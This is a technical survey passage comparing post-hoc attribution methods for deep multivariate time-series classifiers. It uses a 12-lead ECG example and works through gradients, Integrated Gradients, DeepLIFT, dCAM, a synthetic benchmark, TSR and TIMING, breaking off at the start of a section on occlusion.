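# Post-hoc explanation of deep multivariate time-series models: how the methods compare and what they fail to show

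## Deep time-series classifiers and what a post-hoc explanation is

A multivariate time series is a record of several quantities measured together over time, such as the voltages at a patient's electrodes or the temperature and vibration of a pump. A classifier assigns such a record to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "healthy" or "failing". Deep neural networks learn useful patterns from the raw values, whereas older methods often relied on features that an engineer had chosen. Deep networks can be very accurate. *UniCoMTE* (2025), a paper on explaining heart recordings, cites one that outperformed cardiology residents at detecting six abnormalities.

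A deep time-series classifier returns a label and a probability but gives no reason for them. Its intermediate results are long lists of numbers that do not correspond to concepts a doctor or engineer would recognize. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the output produced after training, without changing the model. People use these explanations to check whether a network relies on real signs of a disease or fault, or on accidental patterns in its training data.

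### One ECG as a running example

A 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from twelve viewpoints, called leads. A ten-second recording at 500 readings a second has T = 5,000 time steps. Each lead is a channel, so D = 12. The input x is a table of 60,000 numbers, where x_{t,d} is the voltage at time step t in channel d. The model turns x into class probabilities F(x), which add up to 1, and F_c(x) is the probability it assigns to class c.

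A normal heartbeat leaves a small bump (the P wave), a sharp spike (the QRS complex, whose top is the R peak) and a broader bump (the T wave). Two nearly flat stretches matter for diagnosis. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and the ST segment lies between the QRS complex and the T wave. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) uses clinical guidelines to identify where a cardiologist looks for four heart conditions. The main sign of ischaemia, a reduced blood supply to the heart muscle, is an ST segment that sits too high or too low, usually in the chest leads V1 to V6. The main sign of atrioventricular block, a delay in conduction, is a PR interval longer than 200 milliseconds, or 100 time steps in the example.

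### From series to probabilities

The common network types end in the same way. A last layer computes one number z_c for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

F_c(x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

A convolutional network slides short filters along the time axis. A filter is a small table of weights W. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function σ:

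h_t = σ(Σ_{i,d} W_{i,d} · x_{t+i,d} + b)

The result is large where the series resembles the filter's pattern, and later layers apply further filters to these results. *Deep Learning for Time Series Classification and Extrinsic Regression* (Foumani, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used network with three such layers, whose filters are 8, 5 and 3 steps long. The network averages each final filter's output over the whole series and passes the averages to the softmax. Each value the third layer outputs depends on only 14 consecutive steps, or 28 milliseconds of the example ECG. Networks for long records therefore use longer filters, filters with gaps, or more layers. Some designs filter each channel separately at first, and others mix all channels from the first layer.

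A recurrent network works through the series one step at a time and carries a memory vector h forward:

h_t = σ(W_in · x_t + W_rec · h_{t−1} + b)

In the simplest design, the last vector, h_T, feeds the softmax, so information from the first heartbeat has to persist through thousands of updates to affect the output. During training, the signal used to adjust the weights for early steps tends to shrink towards zero as it passes back through the sequence. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) reduces this problem with gates that control what the memory keeps and drops.

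A transformer lets every time step draw on every other step directly. It computes three vectors for each step, a query, a key and a value, and stacks them into the matrices Q, K and V. It then forms

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) · V

where d_k is the length of a key. Each row of the result is a weighted average of the values at all steps, and the weights depend on how well that step's query matches the other steps' keys. The operation ignores order, so the network has to add information about position to the input. It also needs T² comparisons, 25 million for the example, and many designs group neighbouring steps into patches to cut the cost.

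The balance between these designs has shifted. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke et al., 2026) counts 54 new algorithms for multivariate classification published in 2025. Of these, 16 were transformers, 12 were "foundation" models (pretrained or meant for several tasks), 7 were convolutional and 1 was recurrent. The literature on explanation started with convolutional networks. Every post-hoc method in the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* (Rojat, Puget et al., 2021) is for these networks.

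### Post-hoc, local, and with or without gradients

*Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022) treats a post-hoc explainer as a second function, g, that takes the trained classifier and a dataset as input. The alternative is a model whose own structure is meant to serve as the explanation, such as a small decision tree. A recent example for the 12-lead ECG is *ECG-IMN* (Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues, 2026), in which a deep network generates the weights of a separate linear model for each recording. The linear model then classifies the recording, so its weights show exactly how much each voltage counted.

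The case for building models this way is that a separate explainer can diverge from the computation it describes. *AnchorMoE* (2026) makes this argument and adds that the external checks meant to catch the divergence are unreliable. The point is serious but not decisive, because in the ECG-IMN design a deep network still chooses the weights, and the linear formula doesn't explain that choice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language models, warns that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other.

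Post-hoc explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for the model's output on one input, such as the label "ischaemia" for one patient's ECG. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all inputs. Researchers can build a global explanation from local ones. Gumpfer and colleagues aligned the local maps of many heartbeats and added them together, which revealed patterns in the explanation methods' behaviour that no single map could show.

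Methods also differ in the access they need to the model. Some use gradients, ∂F_c/∂x_{t,d}, which measure how fast a class probability changes as one input value changes. Gradient methods require the network's weights, or at least software that can differentiate through it. Other methods need only the model's outputs. They change part of the input, which is called a perturbation, then run the model again and compare the two results. Perturbation methods work on any classifier, including a commercial one that returns only labels and probabilities.

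Choosing what to put in place of removed values is a recurring problem for perturbation methods, because a network with a fixed input size cannot accept missing values. The replacement usually comes from a baseline, a reference input that stands for "no information". Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, give all zeros and the average input as common baselines for a gradient method that also needs one. Neither is neutral. On an ECG, zero is close to the resting level between waves, which is also where a healthy ST segment lies, so setting the ST segment to zero gives the network a normal reading rather than a missing one. For a pump that runs at 60 degrees, an unscaled zero would be an extreme reading.

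The replacement can also produce an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. If a method flattens half of a QRS complex, the trace drops abruptly in a way that no heart produces. The network still returns a probability, but its training provides no basis for interpreting it, and a change in output may come from the abrupt drop rather than the missing information. Gumpfer and colleagues left perturbation methods out of their comparison for this reason.

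### What an explanation returns

Theissler and colleagues sort explanations into four groups by the part of the series they refer to. The table applies these groups to an ECG that a network has labelled as ischaemia.

| Refers to | What comes back for the ECG | Typical forms |
|---|---|---|
| Time points | A score for each of the 60,000 values, usually drawn as a coloured map | Attribution maps, attention weights |
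| Subsequences | A short stretch, such as a lowered ST segment, that counts towards the class | Shapelets, recurring patterns |
| Whole examples | A typical ischaemic ECG, or this patient's ECG changed just enough to get another label | Prototypes, counterfactuals, summary features |
| Something else | A statement such as "the ST level in V3 stays below a threshold for 80 milliseconds" | Rules, logical formulas, causal graphs |

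The most common form of explanation is an attribution map, a T by D table of scores r_{t,d} with the same shape as the input. A shapelet is a short subsequence whose presence helps to tell classes apart. It need not occur in any real recording, because an algorithm may have learned its shape. A prototype is an example that represents a class or a group of similar series. Theissler and colleagues require a counterfactual to change the input as little as possible, receive a different label and remain a believable series.

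The groups mix post-hoc and built-in explanation methods. Most of the shapelet methods in the 2022 review, for example, belong to classifiers designed around shapelets. Since then, according to *CoLaX* (2026), research has moved from scores for single points towards subsequences and other larger patterns. Some newer methods look for patterns in a network's internal activations instead of its input, so they don't fit these groups well.

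### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation map for an ECG is plausible if it highlights what a cardiologist would expect, and faithful if it highlights what the network used.

Suppose that most of the ischaemia patients in the training data came from one ward, whose ECG machine adds a faint electrical hum to lead V6, and that the network has learned to detect the hum. One map marks the ST segments in V1 to V6, consistent with the guidelines. A cardiologist would approve this map because it is plausible, but it is unfaithful to the network. She would reject a second map that marks the hum in V6 because it looks like nonsense to her, even though that map is faithful and would have exposed the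 fault.

A map can look clinically sensible even if it contains no information about the network. Gumpfer and colleagues scored maps by the share of relevance that falls inside the region the guidelines name. As a control, they included a "map" that was just the height of the ECG signal, with no model involved. For right bundle branch block, a conduction disorder that shows in the tall QRS complex, this map placed 60.7% of its weight in the correct region, against 31.9% for a random map. For atrioventricular block, which shows in the low PR interval, it placed only 12.2% there, against 34.0% for a random map. The study's real maps also varied. On one ischaemia network, two versions of the same method assigned 4.6% and 63.8% of the relevance to the ST segment.

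Gumpfer and colleagues state that their score measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, since a person who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They also object to using correct answers supplied by people to evaluate explanations, because an explanation should also work for a model's mistakes, where the expert's reasons are the wrong ones to look for. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may convince users that the model follows a rationale it does not.

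Faithfulness is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the network's reasoning directly and compare the explanation with it. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as removing the highlighted values and checking how the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. The paper is about language models, but the same difficulty applies to ECG classifiers. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so every such explanation would fail a strict yes-or-no test.

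### Why series are harder than images

Many of these methods come from image recognition, where people can at least partly check a map by looking at it. Theissler and colleagues point out that if a network labels a photograph "rooster" and the map marks the comb, anyone can see that this makes sense. Few people can look at a vibration signal and say which part should matter. Even experts struggle when a map uses the wrong units. Theissler and colleagues describe a study in which two doctors reviewed the highlights of an ECG classifier and found no medical meaning in them, because the highlights never covered an entire interval. The doctors were judging plausibility, so their verdict doesn't show whether the highlights or the classifier was at fault. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* that clinicians may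 struggle to reason about "timestep 47" but can relate to the "onset of tachycardia", an abnormally fast heartbeat. The ECG is a favourable case because it has written guidelines, which many machine sensors lack.

Neighbouring values are also strongly correlated. In the example, two consecutive readings are 2 milliseconds apart and almost equal. If a method replaces one reading in the middle of a T wave, the readings on either side still show the wave, and the model's output barely changes. Each reading may then score near zero even though the wave as a whole determines the label. Pixels have this problem too, and grouping them into patches helps, but a series rarely has visible edges that show where a group should end. Theissler and colleagues note that LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that alter the input, assume that features are independent, which adjacent observations in a series are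 not.

Channels can also carry overlapping information. Lead III of a standard ECG is by definition lead II minus lead I, so a network can get the same information from lead III or from leads I and II together. It is hard to judge whether a map that highlights one of these sources is correct without knowing which one the network used.

An explanation must also assign importance correctly along two axes, time and channel. The 133 datasets that Middlehurst and colleagues collected range from 8 to 17,984 time points and from 2 to 1,345 channels. A map can be right on one axis and wrong on the other, for example by highlighting the right moment in the wrong sensor, and a summary along one axis hides errors along the other. Evaluation often neglects the channels. According to *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), most studies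 that explain ECG classifiers inspect stretches of time by eye and do not measure which leads matter across a dataset. Similarly, the reference regions that Gumpfer and colleagues used specify only the part of the heartbeat and apply to all twelve leads, so highlighting the ST segment counts as correct even in a lead that is uninformative for ischaemia.

Some evidence exists only across multiple readings. Atrioventricular block, for example, shows in the length of the PR interval. A map can highlight the interval, but as Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge, one score per reading cannot express a relation between readings. A cardiologist who sees the PR interval highlighted still doesn't know whether the network responded to its duration, to the shape of the P wave inside it, or to something else in that interval.

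## Gradient-based attribution

An attribution map requires a rule that turns a trained network into T × D scores. The rule that takes the least computation is differentiation. Deep-learning software already computes gradients for training, and one backward pass gives the derivative of an output with respect to all 60,000 voltages of the example ECG. Most of the methods below start from that derivative and are meant to correct a flaw in it.

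### The plain gradient and SmoothGrad

For class c, the plain gradient map is

r_{t,d} = ∂F_c(x) / ∂x_{t,d}

The sign shows whether raising the voltage would raise or lower the probability, though many people plot only the absolute value.

The gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of x, so it can miss an input's importance where the output has levelled off, or saturated. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the map marks x as irrelevant, although x is the only input. The same can happen in an ECG network once the ST segment is so low that lowering it further doesn't change the output.

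Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, shifted an image by an amount too small to see and found that the gradients for a single pixel swung sharply along the way, while the label stayed the same. They concluded that the gradient at one exact point means less than a local average, and they averaged it over n noisy copies of the input:

r = (1/n) Σ_j ∂F_c(x + ε_j) / ∂x, with each ε_j drawn from N(0, σ²)

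Noise of 10% to 20% of the input's range worked best, and averaging more than 50 noisy copies made little further visible difference. The evidence for all this is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and judged the smoothed maps more coherent, but they concede that the speckle might reflect the network's actual dependence on scattered pixels.

Noise set as a percentage of the input range doesn't carry over easily to sensors. If an ECG trace spans 1.5 millivolts, 10% noise adds an error with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.15 millivolts to every reading, which is more than the 0.1-millivolt ST shift that cardiologists commonly treat as significant. Channels with different ranges would each need their own σ.

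### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to get past the flat regions. The method starts at a baseline x′, moves in a straight line to x, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

IG_{t,d}(x) = (x_{t,d} − x′_{t,d}) · ∫₀¹ ∂F_c(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_{t,d} dα

At α = 0 the network receives the baseline, and at α = 1 it receives the real input. In practice, an average over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral, so each map requires one backward pass per point.

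The scores have a property called completeness. They add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

Σ_{t,d} IG_{t,d}(x) = F_c(x) − F_c(x′)

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and provides a practical check. If the attributions do not sum to the difference, the path needs more points.

A product of two inputs is small enough to work by hand. Take F = x₁·x₂ at the point (2, 3). The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁. With a zero baseline the path is (2α, 3α), which gives

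IG₁ = 2 · ∫₀¹ 3α dα = 2 · 1.5 = 3
IG₂ = 3 · ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 3 · 1 = 3

The sum is 6, and F(2, 3) − F(0, 0) = 6 − 0 = 6. With a baseline of (1, 1) the path is (1 + α, 1 + 2α), which gives

IG₁ = 1 · ∫₀¹ (1 + 2α) dα = 1 · 2 = 2
IG₂ = 2 · ∫₀¹ (1 + α) dα = 2 · 1.5 = 3

The sum is 5, and F(2, 3) − F(1, 1) = 6 − 1 = 5. Completeness holds both times.

| Rule | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
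| Plain gradient | 3 | 2 | x₁ |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | tie |
| Integrated Gradients from (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | x₂ |

So one simple function yields all three possible rankings. Completeness doesn't determine which is right, because it fixes only the total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states more generally that how the total is divided among the inputs depends on both the baseline and the path.

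Completeness is one of several axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues use to justify the method. Sensitivity requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one value and produce different outputs, that value receives a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this in the saturation example, while Integrated Gradients satisfies it because completeness implies sensitivity. Implementation invariance requires identical maps for any two networks that give the same output on every input. Among methods that integrate along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

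"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses axioms to justify integrated gradients because every experimental test it considered failed to distinguish a bad attribution map from a badly behaved model or from artefacts of altering the inputs. This criticism of the experiments is fair, but the axioms don't mention the training data, so a method can satisfy all of them while averaging gradients over inputs that we have no reason to expect the network to handle sensibly.

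### What zero means for a sensor

Time-series applications usually set the baseline to zero, but the meaning of zero depends on the preprocessing. If the analyst has standardised each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, zero is the channel's average. For a channel that records whether a ventilator is on, zero may mean "off", which is itself information, although the baseline is meant to represent the absence of information.

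Because the formula multiplies by (x − x′), any reading that equals its baseline gets a score of zero, whatever the network does with it. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same effect in maps that multiply the plain gradient by the input. If black is coded as 0, such a map can never highlight a black ball. Similarly, if a network labels an ECG "normal" because the ST segment is flat, a map with a zero baseline would give that segment almost no credit.

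Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, use a resting ECG as the baseline instead of zeros, because no physiological condition produces an all-zero ECG. If the resting and recorded heartbeats are misaligned, the difference x − x′ is large wherever a peak in one coincides with a flat stretch in the other, and the midpoint of the path has two half-height peaks per beat. Getnet and colleagues therefore shift the resting ECG by up to one heartbeat and keep the shift that gives the largest absolute inner product with the recording. In their test on a network that had to recognise physical exertion, the highest scores fell on the P and T waves. A resting baseline suits that task well, but it would suit diagnosis less well if the patient's resting ECG is itself abnormal.

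*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), on detecting depression from brain recordings, uses two references, zeros and random noise. The noise has the mean and variance of the training data but none of its patterns over time. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), on models that predict quantities rather than classes, warns that the mean of many variables may be a state that never occurs. For instance, the average of many ECGs that are out of step is close to a flat line. Even a path between two realistic states may cross unrealistic ones.

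Averaging over many baselines reduces the dependence on any single one. *FRInGe* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, which computes Integrated Gradients from baselines drawn at random, typically from the training data, and averages the attribution maps. Completeness then holds relative to the average output over those baselines. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws baselines only from the line between one starting baseline and the input. This needs no dataset, but the user must still choose the starting baseline.

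Users still have to choose a reference to compare the input against. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) advise them to ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", which may be the most useful advice. For a failing pump, the answer might be the same pump in normal operation.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

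Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT, which also measures differences from a reference but doesn't follow a path. It runs the network once on the input and once on the reference and records how much each neuron's activation changed. It then works backwards from the output, dividing the change at each layer among the neurons below according to how much their changes account for it, until it reaches the input values. As in Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to the difference in output, but the method needs only one backward pass.

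DeepLIFT compares activations on the input with those on a reference input, so it can assign credit even where the gradient is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. When both inputs are 1, both gradients are zero. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so a method that alters one input at a time also gives them no credit. DeepLIFT gives credit to both inputs. A model could saturate in the same way when two ECG leads show the same sign of ischaemia.

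Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method, starts with the output score and passes it down layer by layer. Each neuron splits its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its activation, though the exact rule varies. Shrikumar and colleagues note that, apart from adjustments for numerical stability, the original rules are equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, up to a scaling factor. In that form, LRP has the saturation problem and an implicit zero baseline. DeepLIFT makes the baseline explicit. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which documents software for these methods, calls the baseline DeepLIFT's only crucial setting apart from the rule for nonlinear layers.

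Both methods break implementation invariance. The chain rule of calculus guarantees that a gradient comes out the same whichever intermediate steps the computation takes, and no such rule holds for finite differences. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that always agree:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Implementation invariance requires a method to give the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. The networks f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) are equal for every input, and both return 1 at (3, 1). With a reference input of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's basic rule scores x₁ and x₂ at 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g, so it violates the axiom. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*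 (2023) lists SmoothGrad among the other methods that satisfy the axiom.

How serious the failure is depends on what the map is for. It is a problem for someone who wants to know how the inputs affect the label, because two interchangeable networks can get different maps. But someone studying how this particular network reaches the label might expect the map to depend on the network's wiring, and a method that satisfies the axiom can't supply that information.

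### Class activation maps and dCAM

Class activation maps (CAM) use the averaging layer at the end of many convolutional networks, which makes the class score z_c a weighted sum of the final filters' average outputs. CAM splits this score by time step. At each step, it multiplies every filter's output by that filter's weight for class c and adds up the products. The resulting values, one per step, sum to the last layer's contribution to z_c, up to a constant factor. CAM needs no gradients, but a variant called Grad-CAM uses them in place of the weights, so it also works on convolutional networks without the averaging layer.

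In an ordinary convolutional network, CAM cannot show which channels mattered, because the first layer mixes them all and nothing in the last layer belongs to a particular channel. On a twelve-lead ECG, CAM can locate the T wave in time but highlights all twelve leads equally.

*dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) first considers filtering each channel separately, which gives a map per channel but leaves the network unable to detect patterns that involve several channels at once. Across 23 public datasets, mean accuracy fell from 0.758 to 0.701 for the plain convolutional design.

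Their own method, dimension-wise CAM (dCAM), keeps the channels together but shuffles their order. The network receives D copies of the series stacked in rows, each with the channels rotated by one place, so that every channel occupies every position once. A filter covers all the channels in a row, and its weights belong to positions instead of channels. After training, the method works as follows:

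1. Put the channels in a random order, build the stack and compute a CAM for each row. Do this for 100 random orders.
2. For each channel and each position, average the CAM values over all the orders in which that channel sat in that position.
3. At each time step, compute how much a channel's average varies from position to position. If moving a channel around makes no difference, the channel doesn't matter at that moment.
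4. Multiply this variance by the overall activation at that time step, which suppresses moments that are unimportant in every channel.

Boniol and colleagues tested the maps on series with planted patterns. In the harder version, the class depended on whether patterns in two channels occurred at the same time. They scored each map by the area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On one such 10-channel dataset, dCAM scored 0.43 with its best network, while CAM and the separate-filter version both scored about 0.025, close to the 0.021 of a random map. Where each channel could be judged on its own, the separate-filter version scored 0.92, compared with 0.46 for the best dCAM result. With 100 channels and coinciding patterns, dCAM's score dropped to near zero, but its networks classified barely better than chance there, so there was little to explain.

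dCAM is post-hoc only in a limited sense. It needs a network trained on the stacked input and can't explain a classifier that somebody has already deployed. The extra training doesn't seem to hurt, since mean accuracy was 0.770 for the stacked convolutional network. Other designs with a map per channel have the same restriction. Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *ProtoTSNet*, reran two of them, MTEX-CNN and XCM, and could not reproduce their published performance.

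### The right time but the wrong channel

All these methods except CAM and its relatives return a score for every channel at every time step. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested whether the scores pick out the right channel, using data where they knew which channel was right.

They built 70 synthetic datasets for two-class problems, each with 50 channels and 50 time steps. Seven random processes supplied the background, from plain Gaussian noise to autoregressive and periodic series. In most cases, they then added 1 to every value in a block of channels and steps for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. Across ten designs, the block could be large (over 35% of all values) or small (under 10%), and fixed in the middle or moving from sample to sample. In the "rare" designs, it covered under 5% of the values,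 in either a few channels or a short stretch of time. In two designs, the block's position determined the class, rather than its sign. They also used handwritten digits, treated as series of 28 channels by 28 steps.

Ismail and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on an LSTM, an LSTM with attention to earlier inputs, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer. Their main results cover only models with accuracy above 95%. Six of the methods used gradients or similar backward passes: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, and two methods that combine such passes with ideas from Shapley values. The other four altered the input. They used a random map as a control.

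For each map they selected the highest-scoring values that together held a given share of the total relevance, from 0% to 100%, and replaced them with fresh draws from the background process. This avoids out-of-distribution inputs but is possible only because the data are synthetic. At each level they recorded the loss of accuracy, along with precision and recall. Precision was the share of the selected relevance that fell on planted values, and recall was the share of the relevance on planted values that the selection captured.

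No method was consistently best, and the type of network affected the results more than the choice of method did. On the LSTM, removing the values a method ranked highest lowered accuracy about as much as removing values at random. Across the benchmark, methods were much better at finding informative time steps than informative channels. Recall for channels was very high and precision very low, because a map that highlighted a time step tended to highlight nearly every channel at that step.

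A follow-up comparison suggests that mixing the time and channel axes degrades the saliency maps. When a convolutional network treated the whole table as an image, its maps separated informative channels from the rest. A TCN also produced readable maps when it received each digit as one channel of 784 steps, but the maps deteriorated when the same digit was split into 2 or 28 channels. Ismail and colleagues call the exact mathematical mechanism an open question.

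The first layer may explain part of this. In the simple recurrent network described earlier, the gradient for step t is W_inᵀ multiplied by a vector backpropagated through the hidden state. All channels at that step share this vector, so their gradients differ only because of their input weights, which are the same at every step. When the vector is large, every channel with sizeable weights gets a large score, including uninformative channels unless training has pushed their weights close to zero.

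One main objection to the benchmark is that the planted signal is a static cue. It is a constant shift, and even the designs based on position use a constant block. A network can detect it by averaging a few values, without learning a shape, an order of events or a delay, so the results may not carry over to a task like measuring a PR interval.

The other objection, which Ismail and colleagues acknowledge, is that the network need not use the whole block. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, raise the same problem for synthetic tests in general. With Gaussian noise, the average of three planted values has the correct sign about 96% of the time, which is enough to pass the 95% threshold, and a large block contains more than 875 values. A faithful map could therefore give most of the block little or no attribution.

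Redundancy, the second objection, doesn't explain the main result, though. It could account for maps that omit channels carrying signal, but the methods failed by highlighting channels that carried none. The recall measure is also weighted by relevance, so planted values that a map scores near zero barely lower its recall. The networks may still have responded slightly to the empty channels at those steps. If so, the maps were accurate, and it was a mistake to count those channels as irrelevant when scoring the maps.

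### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

Since the maps were better at time than at channels, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the two separately. Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR) can sit on top of any attribution method R:

1. Compute the ordinary map R(x).
2. For each time step t, set all channels at t to zero, recompute the map, and add up the absolute changes over the whole table. The sum is the time score, Δ_t.
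3. Discard the steps whose time score is below a threshold.
4. For each remaining step, set one channel at a time to zero, recompute the map, and again add up the absolute changes. The sum is the channel score, Δ_d.
5. The final score for channel d at step t is Δ_t · Δ_d.

The method takes a lot of computation because it needs a new map for every step or channel it zeroes. If the threshold keeps 10% of the steps, a benchmark series takes 50 + 5 × 50 = 300 maps, and the example ECG takes 5,000 + 500 × 12 = 11,000. With Integrated Gradients at 50 points per map, one patient's ECG takes 550,000 backward passes. A faster variant scores each step and each channel once, which takes T + D maps, or 5,012 for the ECG.

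The published gains are for the TCN. The table gives areas under the precision-recall curve. DeepSHAP is a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several references.

| Method | Middle Box | Moving Box |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Plain gradient with TSR | 0.399 | 0.335 |

This is a real improvement, but the scores remain low and are only about 0.05 above DeepSHAP's on each dataset. Removing the highlighted values also hurt the model more than before. On Moving Box, the area under the accuracy curve was 84.00, down from 95.35 with the plain gradient. TSR did not improve SmoothGrad maps, perhaps because their added noise makes the differences between maps unreliable.

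Step 4 of the published TSR algorithm is ambiguous. The wording refers to masking a channel at time t, but the formula sets the channel to zero at every time step. Under the formula, the map is a profile over time multiplied by a profile over channels. It can't show that V1 mattered in the first second and V6 in the next, because it would highlight both leads in both seconds. Such a product can represent a rectangular block exactly, so the benchmark may overstate how well the method works. TSR also reintroduces the zero baseline, and it measures changes in the map rather than in the model's output.

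### TIMING: keeping segments while integrating

Jang and colleagues changed the path used in Integrated Gradients, while other variants change the coordinates and integrate over frequencies instead of time steps. With a zero baseline, every point on the ordinary path is αx, the original series x scaled by a factor α between 0 and 1. Jang and colleagues see two faults in this path. First, the relations between values at different times stay the same along it, so the method can't measure the effect of disrupting them. Second, the scaled series may be unlike anything in the training data, as with a heartbeat at a tenth of its normal height.

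Their method, TIMING, keeps randomly chosen segments at full strength and scales down only the rest. Let M be a table of zeros and ones, with 0 for a value that stays and 1 for a value that shrinks. The points on the path are

α(M ⊙ x) + (1 − M) ⊙ x

where ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry. The score is

TIMING_{t,d}(x) = E_M [ x_{t,d} · ∫₀¹ ∂F_c(α(M ⊙ x) + (1 − M) ⊙ x) / ∂x_{t,d} dα | M_{t,d} = 1 ]

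This is the average Integrated Gradients score of a value over random choices of M, counting only those in which the value shrinks. Computing a full integral for each M would take a lot of computation. Jang and colleagues prove that the order of the average and the integral can be swapped, so the algorithm follows a single path and draws new segments at every point. At each point it restores the chosen segments to their original values, computes the gradient and ignores the entries inside the segments. It then divides each value's total by the number of times that value was outside the segments. By default it draws 50 segments per point, each 10 to 48 steps long and within one channel. Computing a map took about 0.04 seconds.

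TIMING retains sensitivity and implementation invariance but not completeness. In the product example at (2, 3), if x₂ stays at 3 in half of the draws while x₁ shrinks, the score of x₁ is 2 · 3 = 6 in those draws and 3 in the others, so it averages 4.5. By the same reasoning, x₂ also gets 4.5. The scores sum to 9, although the output changed by only 6. They still rank the inputs, but they can't be read as shares of the output change.

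Points on the new path are closer to x, which should make them more realistic on average. This isn't guaranteed, because a segment at full height next to a stretch at a tenth of its height creates a jump at each end of the segment, which a heart wouldn't produce either.

The main tests used a small recurrent network. On MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records, the network predicted death in hospital from 48 hours of data in 32 channels. On the cumulative removal score published with the method, TIMING reached 0.366 and Integrated Gradients 0.342, with standard errors of 0.021. Keeping random single values instead of segments gave at most 0.354, so the segments account for about half of the gain. In a wider comparison over six datasets, the improvement ranged from 1.0% for an appliance dataset to 109.8% for simulated boiler faults when zeros replaced the removed values. When averages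 replaced them, the gap on MIMIC-III narrowed, with TIMING at 0.250 and Integrated Gradients at 0.243. On Switch-Feature, a synthetic dataset with known answers, precision rose only from 0.918 to 0.926 and recall from 0.433 to 0.434.

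## Occlusion, Shapley values and surrogate models

The methods below need only a network's outputs, so they also work where gradients are unavailable.

### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one value, or a window W of neighbouring values, and records how far the class probability falls:

r_W = F_c(x) − F_c(x with W replaced)

A positive score means that the window supported class c. Each window takes one run of the network, so scoring every reading of the example ECG separately takes 60,000 runs. Windows of 100 time steps in one lead reduce this to 600. But choosing the window size requires some idea of how long the relevant pattern is, as Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed point out in *TimeREISE* (2022). A short window leaves most of a T wave in place, and a long one can cover several waves without showing which mattered.

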